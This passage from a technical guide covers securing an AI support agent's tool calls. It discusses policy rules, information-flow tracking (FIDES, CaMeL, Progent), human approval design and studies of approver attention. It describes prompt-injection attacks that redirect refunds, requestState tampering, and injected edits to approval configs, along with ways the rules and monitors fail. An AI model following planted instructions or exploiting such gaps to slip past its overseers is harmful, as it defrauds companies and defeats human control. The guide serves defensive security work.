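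Limits on arguments and destinations are more precise. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the company's policy language, gives an example that lets one named user issue refunds below $500. Such limits work well for numbers and fixed lists but badly for free text. Microsoft's *Supplemental*, a guide to policies in its Agent Governance Toolkit, includes a rule that blocks any database query containing the words DROP, DELETE, TRUNCATE or ALTER. The rule would allow an UPDATE command that overwrote every customer's address but block a harmless search for tickets containing the word "delete". A read-only database credential would block the update and allow the search.

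The company needs a cap on total refunds as well as on each refund, because an attacker can split $1,000 into ten refunds of $100. Rate limits are a weaker substitute for a cap on the total. One of Microsoft's sample rules allows 30 web requests a minute, which would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but the same limit on refunds would allow 43,200 a day. An attacker can also exploit a cap on the total by using up the day's allowance, which stops genuine customers from getting refunds.

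Under denial by default, a call that matches no rule doesn't run. This protects the company when a server gains a tool that nobody has reviewed, but it also blocks every legitimate new tool until someone writes a rule for it.

Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes blocking network access after an agent has read sensitive local data, even if the policy permits each action alone. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), the policy raises the whole session's label to Confidential after such a read and then blocks uploads to a public service. Like session tiers, these rules belong in the client or the gateway.

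### A policy for the support agent

The invented company could give its gateway eight rules:

1. Block a refund to anything except the payment method the customer originally used.
2. Block a refund of a charge that is not on the ticket author's account.
3. Block a refund larger than the part of the charge not yet refunded.
4. Allow a refund of up to $100, as long as the day's total stays within $2,000.
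5. Allow a change to the postcode or phone number in the ticket author's record.
6. Allow a reply to the ticket's author.
7. Allow the agent to read the wiki, the open ticket and the ticket author's records.
8. Block everything else.

Suppose the gateway checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies. For the double charge, the agent proposes refunding $19 to the customer's card. The gateway looks up the charge. Rule 1 does not apply because the card matches, rule 2 does not apply because the charge is on the author's account, and rule 3 does not apply because nobody has refunded it yet. Rule 4 allows the call, and the gateway forwards it to the payments server.

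In another ticket, a planted instruction leads the agent to propose refunding a $90 order to a gift card, and rule 1 blocks the call. If the agent had mistakenly tried to refund $190 for the $19 charge, rule 3 would have blocked that call.

Suppose someone moves rule 4 to the top because most refunds are small and this saves the gateway some look-ups. The $90 refund is under the cap, so the gateway allows it and never reaches the rule about gift cards. Microsoft's proxy also lets the first matching rule decide the result. In AWS's system, a matching block always overrides a matching permission, so it would block the gift card refund whatever the order of the rules. Progent gets the same result by checking its blocking rules first.

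The AWS approach is safer for a policy that several people edit, but it makes exceptions slightly harder to write because a new permission cannot override an existing block. To make an exception for expired cards, for example, the company has to edit rule 1 itself.

The policy is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. The gateway has to identify the ticket's author from a login, because anyone can type another customer's name into a ticket. It also has to count refunds that are still in progress, or two simultaneous calls could each pass the check and together exceed the daily cap. Sankar and colleagues' system handles a similar problem by recording each permitted call before it runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

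Even then, the rules cannot establish whether a customer deserves a refund, so someone who lies about a genuine $60 purchase passes every check. They also don't control the wording of replies, although rule 7 reduces the harm a reply can do by keeping other customers' records out of the session.

### Ready-made policies from Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a much shorter policy that blocks every write by denying all users permission to call any MCP tool whose `tool.isReadOnly` attribute is false or missing. An administrator can attach the policy to an organisation, a folder or a project. An agent that tries to call a blocked tool gets an error.

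This policy is a good default for a production project that agents should only inspect. It automatically blocks any tool added later without a label. But it relies on the tool's read-only annotation, so a tool falsely labeled read-only gets through. It also doesn't restrict sensitive reads. The support agent could not do its job under this policy, which would block all 1,000 of its daily writes.

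Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit offers more choice. Its proxy sits in front of an MCP server and has four built-in policy levels.

| Level | Intended use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Demonstrations and early testing | Allows every call |
| Standard | Development and staging | Blocks obviously dangerous tools and allows most others |
| Strict | High-security environments | Allows only listed tools, mainly for reading |
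| Enterprise | Starting point for production | Blocks some tools and filters file paths and arguments |

Microsoft recommends starting with the standard level, but the strict level is a better start for a server in tier 3. The sample standard policy blocks the command line but ends with a rule that allows any other tool, so a refund tool would run with no limit on the amount. At the strict level, the tool would not run until the company had written a rule for it.

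That sample also shows why a company should test a policy with calls it expects the policy to block. One rule allows the agent to read files unless the path contains words such as "credentials", and the last rule allows everything. The guide does not specify whether the proxy immediately refuses a path that fails the condition or checks it against the next rule. If it continues through the rules, the last one would let the agent read the credentials. The proxy checks only tool calls and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged, so it would not stop a poisoned tool description from reaching the agent.

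### Tracking where data came from

Fixed rules check a call's arguments but usually not where those arguments came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels.

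Microsoft illustrates this with a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both. Only Alex is, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. This example involves no attacker. To stop injections, a second policy allows consequential calls only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make them.

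The second policy would stop the support agent if applied directly, because every session begins with an untrusted ticket. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable that the main model can't access. A separate model without tools reads the variable and can return a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "is this a complaint about a double charge?" The main model then plans the next step from that answer, which is too short to carry an instruction.

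Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The counts below exclude cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that were harmless, and the percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy on | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
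| FIDES, policy on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped the attacks with or without FIDES's variables. The variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but FIDES still completed about half of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent (averaged over the four settings). A stronger model, o1, used the variables better. Some failures were by design, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

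Label tracking can also restrict too much. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that FIDES flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which untrusted data had not spread and missed 23 of 40 in which the data indirectly influenced the agent's actions. The competing system wrongly flagged one of the 140 and missed three of the 40, though its developers ran the comparison.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats a data source that a developer forgets to label as trusted and public, which is the opposite of denial by default. Once an untrusted item enters the main model's context, FIDES marks the rest of the run as untrusted. If the support agent read its tickets directly and every write tool refused untrusted data,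 all 1,000 daily writes would be refused or need a person's approval.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside data, and an interpreter then runs the program. For a refund, the program might read an order number, look up the order, check for a second charge and refund it. Text in the order can supply a value but can't add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the interpreter also checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from.

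Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, report that CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while still completing many tasks. They argue that AgentDojo makes this too easy, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase in which the agent learns at checkout that it must log in first, and CaMeL completed none of them.

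Designs from 2026 extend the idea but don't remove this difficulty. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps and reject a bad plan early. It made the same blocking decision as CaMeL for 59 of 75 AgentDojo plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its plans have to cover many possible screens, so they averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

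### Policies written for each task

Progent restricts which tool calls an agent can make but not how it plans. A language model writes rules about tools and arguments based on the user's request, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the current ones block. If they would, the change needs approval, so an injected instruction can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. Otherwise, the change takes effect automatically.

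Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss in completed tasks. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They ran both tests with GPT-4o and automatically approved every proposed policy expansion to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

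Progent did much worse on Li and colleagues' tasks, as the following table shows. The first figure in each pair is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% | 10.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
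| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0% | 3.3% / 0.5% |

Li and colleagues found that Progent assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The attack success rates were therefore low partly because the agent could do so little. The models were old by 2026, and newer ones might write better rules. A better model is less likely to fix CaMeL's failure, because CaMeL sets its plan before the agent sees the information it needs.

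Sapien, from October 2026, tries to keep the rules flexible by letting them refer to the results of earlier calls. In the refund example, its policy requires the agent to read the transaction history first, then lets it send money only to a sender and in an amount found there. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list.

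Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for allowlists. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it blocked 64.6% of attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice the share that an allowlist blocked. These figures are not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which also reflects the model's own resistance to attacks. Agents restricted by Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent, partly because some rules were too literal. For example, one rule checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database called it "London Luxury".

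CaMeL, Progent and Sapien all assume that the request is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for customer support, where the request is a stranger's ticket. If a model wrote the policy from the ticket, an attacker could ask for a refund to a gift card and get a policy that permits it. The company could use its own standing instructions as the request instead, but these are the same for every ticket, so it may as well write one policy by hand and review it carefully.

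### What a hand-written policy costs

The closest test of this approach is Sankar and colleagues' study of simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. They wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the software applies the rules as written. Without the rules, agents running on five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, compared with none when the rules were applied.

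The policy reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the policy, 68.9% with it when refusals gave no reason, and 70.9% when refusals named the broken rule and gave a hint. Explanations therefore seem worth including, although an agent might repeat them to a customer who is trying to find out the cap. The proof does not show that the rules are complete. A language model acting as judge still found violations of the written company policy in 6.5% of guarded conversations, down from 9.7%. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, but others may concern rules that nobody had turned into code.

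A policy that is too strict interferes far more with harmless tasks. In a separate test with prompt injections, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Harmful sequences of permitted calls are still hard to catch with rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five general rules on recorded agent runs. The rules require approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. They flagged 71.8% of 483 attack sequences, but also 29.3% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 79.2% of harmless runs in its banking setting. The recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules mostly flagged any risky action, whatever had come before it. More specific rules,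 such as one that checks where a payee's details came from, were better at separating attacks from normal work.

In the invented company, a customer could falsely report ten genuine $90 orders as missing, each in a separate ticket. The gateway would allow every refund, and the $900 total would fit under the daily cap. To stop this, the gateway needs a per-customer limit that carries over between sessions.

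Someone also has to keep the rules consistent. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that maintain separate copies of a policy, where a new threshold reaches only two of the copies. It proposes generating all the copies from a single source. If the invented company lowered its refund cap to $50 in the gateway but not in the payment system, it might not notice until a call bypassed the gateway.

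Staff can find and correct mistakes in a fixed rule because the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result. Before enforcing the policy, the company can run a month of past refunds, about 1,500, through the rules and read every one they would have refused. This would reveal problems such as an expired card or a mistyped account number before they delayed a customer's refund.

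## Designing the approval step for write actions

A fixed rule can check that a refund matches a charge but not whether the customer deserves it, so the company will want a person to decide on some writes. In an approval step, a person accepts or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. The gateway should apply its rules first and send the person only the calls that pass, so that nobody spends time rejecting a gift-card refund that rule 1 already blocks.

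### Choosing which writes need a person

The case for asking a person to approve a write depends on how hard the write is to reverse, how many people it affects, how much it could cost, and whether the agent has read untrusted content in the same session. The support agent's three kinds of write compare as follows.

| Write | Can staff reverse it? | Whom it reaches | What one bad call could cost |
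|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Rarely, once the money has left | One customer | Up to $100 under rule 4 |
| Record update | Yes, until someone acts on the new value | One customer | A lost parcel or a stolen account |
| Reply | No | The ticket's author | A false promise or a leaked detail |

A write should count as reversible only if staff can undo its effects as well as restore the stored data. If an agent changes a postcode, staff can restore the old one in seconds, but that won't bring back a parcel already sent to the new one.

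The support agent reads a stranger's ticket before every write, so untrusted content raises the risk of all three kinds of write and can't help the company choose between them.

### What official guidance asks for

Two sets of government guidance from 2026 use similar criteria. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with two US agencies and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out. The guide's examples include system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. An agent that made this decision itself could follow an injected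 instruction to treat a refund as routine.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. IMDA asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. These cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase price. For the support agent, unusual behaviour might mean a third refund to the same customer in a month.

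One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can turn such criteria into a rule. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT ticket on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable because an impostor could read data before staff reset the password again.

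Read literally, both sets of guidance would require approval for most of the support agent's work. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions, and these make up 850 of the agent's 1,000 daily writes. A reply to a customer is also network egress. The six agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Issuing refunds and reading customer records hardly fit that description, so a company that runs such an agent departs from this advice and should record its reasons.

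Neither text is legally binding. The six agencies' disclaimer describes their material as general and not legal advice. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, presents the framework as guidance. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Model Context Protocol only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and even its mandatory rules are not law. A contract, a sector regulator or the company's own policy may still require approval.

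### What approval costs at 30 seconds a decision

| What a person approves | Decisions a day | Staff time a day | Writes that run without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | None |
| Refunds and replies | 850 | 7 hours 5 minutes | 150 record updates |
| Refunds and record updates | 200 | 100 minutes | 800 replies |
| Refunds only | 50 | 25 minutes | 150 record updates, 800 replies |

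One person would need more than a full working day, without a break, to approve every write. Limiting approval to tier 3 would barely reduce that work, because the tier contains 850 of the writes if the company sets tiers by server and all of them if it sets tiers by session. The company therefore has to decide whether to use a rule or a person to check each kind of write.

Thirty seconds is enough to compare an amount with a charge, but not to read a long complaint. At two minutes a decision, refunds alone would take 100 minutes, and approving every write would take more than 33 hours, or the work of at least four people. Requests also arrive unevenly, so a customer who contacts the company at night would wait until morning unless it staffs a night shift.

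The invented company should probably start with refunds only. It would change rule 4 so that a refund of up to $100 goes to a person for approval instead of running automatically. False alarms from its screen for hostile text would add roughly 50 approvals a day, bringing the total time spent on approvals to about 50 minutes a day.

That leaves the record updates and most replies to the gateway's rules. Those rules wouldn't stop an impostor with a customer's stolen login from changing the record, or the agent from promising a discount the company doesn't offer. Approving the updates as well would take another 75 minutes a day, which is worthwhile if account theft costs the company more than the extra staff time.

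Requiring human approval for every write still leaves the agent's reads unchecked, including any web request that leaks data through its URL. The approval step also depends on approvers noticing harmful calls, which is discussed in the next section.

### Approving a whole plan or a batch

A person can also approve several writes at once. Under plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person accepts, edits or rejects the list. This works well for a long task with many predictable writes, but it would save the support team little time because the agent averages only one write per ticket. The person also has to decide before the agent has looked everything up. If a step is listed only as "refund the duplicate charge", approving it means accepting whatever amount the agent later chooses.

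Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, avoids this problem by attaching limits to the approval. Before its payroll agent starts each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed its limits, so one approval covers the whole payroll. But the ceiling would not, by itself, catch an overpayment to one employee if the total stayed below it.

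In batch approval, a reviewer sees many calls together after the agent has proposed the actual calls. At the end of the day, a member of the billing team could review all 50 refunds in a table, sorted by customer and amount. This would make some frauds easier to spot, such as the ten false reports of missing orders that the gateway's rules let through. But a long list encourages skimming, and every customer has to wait until the end of the day. The gateway must also treat the approved batch as fixed, so that any refund the agent adds afterwards needs its own decision.

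### What the approver should see

The gateway should build the approval request from the tool call it is about to forward. If the agent writes the request, an injected instruction can make it describe a $190 refund as a $19 one. For the double charge, the request might look like this:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund $19.00 | The call's arguments |
| Charge | Second charge for the same order, $19.00, nothing refunded yet | Payment system |
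| Destination | The card the customer paid with | Payment system |
| Earlier refunds | None to this customer in the past 90 days | Payment system |
| Customer's message | The ticket, marked as untrusted | Tickets server |
| Expiry | Four hours from now | Gateway |

A request to update a record should show the old and new values side by side, and a request to send a reply should show the recipient and the full text.

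The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. IMDA recommends short approval requests instead of long logs, with useful extra facts such as the action's risk or a confidence score. A score from the agent deserves little weight, because an attacker who can change the agent's action can probably change its score too.

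A plain-language explanation helps approvers understand technical actions, but they also need to see the call itself. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands before asking for approval. In one example from the framework, a command saves a compressed copy of an entire database, and the explanation describes this as "a read-only operation". That is true of the original database, but the command also creates a new file containing all its data. An approver who sees the file's destination can check who else has access to it.

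The approver needs to know enough to recognise a bad refund and have enough authority to refuse it. At the invented company, this means someone in billing who can open the payment history and whose manager doesn't judge them by how fast they clear the queue. IMDA's counterexample is people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering skill to review it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that approvers justify their decisions in writing.

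The approver must also be someone other than the person who asked for the refund. Many products ask the user to confirm actions, which makes sense for a personal assistant. In customer support, however, the user may be an attacker who would confirm their own request.

### Tying the approval to one call

An approval should permit one call, with the arguments the approver saw, for a limited time. The gateway can compute a digest of the arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument does. It stores the digest with the approver's name and an expiry time, then recomputes it just before the call runs. If the two digests differ, the gateway refuses the call. Without this check, the agent could get approval for a $19 refund and then issue one for $190.

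The gateway should recheck its own rules before it runs an approved request, because a colleague may have already refunded a charge while the agent's refund request was waiting for approval.

A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guide shows the danger of relying on old permissions. An agent that sorts customer support tickets keeps using authorisation decisions made at startup. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component and uses the agent to call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

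If nobody answers before the approval request expires, the gateway should refuse the call and put the ticket in a queue for staff. IMDA also recommends denying calls by default when approvers are unreachable. If unanswered calls ran automatically, an attacker could avoid review by sending tickets overnight, when nobody is available to answer.

### How a call can pause for an answer

A server can also ask for confirmation itself. Under older versions of MCP, the original request stayed open while the server waited for an answer, which was awkward for services that spread their traffic over many machines. The July 2026 version splits the exchange into two separate requests. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure, which would work as follows for a refund:

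1. The client sends the refund call.
2. The server replies with the status `input_required` and a question. It can add `requestState`, a string that holds whatever the server needs in order to continue.
3. The client gets an answer from the user or another source.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new request number, with the answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server checks both and either issues the refund or refuses.

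Any of the server's machines can handle the second request, because the string contains what it needs. In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) presents this as a way for company agents to wait for approval without keeping a connection open. In Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Supabase's head of product welcomed the change because it lets the company's tools get confirmation for the cost of a new project or for a query that would delete data. Confirming deletions would not have prevented the theft of Supabase access tokens described earlier, because the assistant deleted nothing.

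The string passes through the client, which could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that is about to ask whether to delete three files. Its string records step 1 and the file names. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file, and the server deletes that file without asking anyone. Encoding the string does not protect it. The sample string in the Model Context Protocol release-candidate notes decodes to a step number and three file names.

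The final specification therefore requires servers to protect any string that affects permissions and to reject altered ones. It also recommends including the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the important arguments. The gateway should store much the same details with its own approvals.

This procedure doesn't prove that a person answered, because the client supplies the answer and a poorly built or malicious client can return "yes" without asking anyone. A server also isn't allowed to send the question to a client that hasn't declared support for it. In that case, Körbächer recommends that the server cleanly refuse a destructive action. The invented company should keep its main approval step in the gateway, which can send the request to the billing team, and treat any question from the payments server as an extra check.

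### Why an approved action may run twice

Suppose a person approves a $19 partial refund on a $90 order. The payments server sends the money, but the connection fails before its confirmation reaches the gateway, so the gateway sends the call again. The digest matches, the approval has not expired, and rule 3 allows the refund because $71 of the charge remains, so the customer receives $38 instead of $19.

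An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The NSA points out that MCP does not enforce idempotency and leaves it to developers, who may overlook it. The agency recommends putting expiry times and replay protection in messages. The July specification adds a warning that an expiry time and a digest don't guarantee single use. They limit how long someone can reuse the string and for which call, but a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

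The usual solution is an idempotency key. The gateway gives each approved refund a unique number, and the payments server stores that number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the server returns the first result without sending more money. The gateway must reuse the number when it retries, since a new number would make the retry look like a new refund.

If the payments server doesn't support such keys, the gateway should mark the approval as used before it sends the call. If the call fails, the gateway should look up the refund's status or refer the case to a person instead of retrying automatically. Some customers would wait longer for a refund that never went out, but staff can correct that more easily than they can recover a duplicate payment.

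### How standing permissions weaken the rule

People who keep approving the same tool soon want to approve it permanently. By default, GitLab's coding assistant asks before it uses an MCP tool. The user can approve the tool for the rest of the session, or for all later sessions by adding an `approvedTools` setting to a configuration file. The setting can list particular tools or be `true`, which approves all the server's current and future tools. GitLab advises using `true` only for servers the user completely trusts. Even then, if a trusted vendor later added a delete tool, the assistant could run it even though no one had decided to allow it.

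One of GitLab's sample configurations pre-approves the `write_file` tool along with one for reading files. The approval covers every call to the tool, whatever its arguments. If the invented company approved its refund tool this way, a person who reviewed one $19 refund would also be approving every later refund, and only the gateway's rules would limit the amount.

A project's configuration file also overrides the user's own settings for the same server, so a cautious user could open a shared project in which a colleague has already approved everything. If the pre-approved `write_file` tool can write to that file, an injected instruction could make the agent add further approvals, which would apply after the next restart. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide advises against letting agents change their own privileges.

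Approval for a riskier action sometimes lasts longer than approval for a safer one. In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, although a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy request approval again when a later command looks suspicious, but this works only if its monitor flags the command.

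A standing permission does the same job as a tool-call policy, so the company should write it as one, with limits on the arguments, a named owner and an end date. For example, if the billing team has approved every small refund for duplicate charges over the past three months, the company could allow those below $20 automatically. An administrator should add that rule at the gateway, and any change to the tool's definition should suspend the rule until someone reviews the change.

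### Drafts, delays and undo

An agent can save a draft that only staff can send, instead of asking for approval before the call. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and human reviewers validate them. In customer support, this gives strong protection because the agent no longer needs a tool for sending replies. But someone would have to read all 800 replies, which takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. The company could reserve drafts for sensitive tickets, such as legal threats and bereavements.

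Delaying replies takes much less staff time than approving each one. The tickets server could hold each reply for ten minutes, during which staff can cancel it. If the screen flags the fifth in a series of similar tickets, staff can stop the replies to the first four. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices a problem in time, and it makes a live conversation frustratingly slow.

Undo is best for the 150 record updates, provided the database keeps the old values, but someone still has to find the mistakes. Dayos reviews a sample of its agent's automatic actions every two weeks, so a bad change could stay in place that long. A false phone number could let an impostor take over an account much sooner.

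The invented company could therefore text the old phone number whenever the agent changes a customer's details, and hold parcels for a day after a postcode change. The text reaches the person most likely to know whether the request was genuine, and it takes no staff time unless that person objects.

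## How well human approval works, and when an automated reviewer does better

An approval step protects the invented company only if the person in billing notices a bad refund among dozens of good ones. In a large test of human approval, Anthropic compared people with the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model that accepts or blocks the agent's actions.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

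For the study, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

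The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

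If either a person or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6.

How a company combines the two checks also matters. If a person could overrule the reviewer's blocks and approved as readily as the testers did, only 137 of the dangerous commands would stay blocked. People would probably look harder at a request that came with a warning, but the study did not test this.

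The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The billing team would handle about 100 approvals a day, including refunds and the extra checks that screening alarms trigger. If one person handled them all in one sitting and tired at the same rate as the testers, they would make half the decisions after their performance had dropped. Splitting the queue between people might help, although Anthropic does not report whether a break restores attention.

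### Limits of the study

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the human rate is only about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The study's design is a bigger concern. The testers worked outside their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting an employer's database. The study also tested only coding commands, and billing staff may recognise a wrong refund more easily than a tester recognises a destructive command. In addition, Anthropic commissioned the study and sells auto mode.

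The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires a false alarm rate, which Anthropic did not give for this study. The nearest figure is from March 2026, when Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own employees.

These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular team, but the gap is so wide that a company should not assume its approvers do much better without testing them.

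### What approval rates can and can't show

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests deserved rejection, as was known for the planted command. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is often attributed to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to them, but careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves even more, about 99% of the requests it gets.

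Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they engage more when there is something substantial to judge. But people also reject plans they merely want to improve, so this figure does not show that they would spot a dangerous step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% said they stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

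Many users avoid approval prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear.

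Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. So before the company automates small refunds after three months of unbroken approvals, as suggested earlier, someone should recheck a sample of the approved refunds without time pressure.

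### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, some approved manually and some run in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

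These users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or more experience. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if just as many sessions ended badly. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

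### Why people miss harmful requests

In 1983, long before AI agents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to agents and connects it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2010 field experiment, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found a related habit of accepting consent dialogs almost automatically when they resembled familiar ones.

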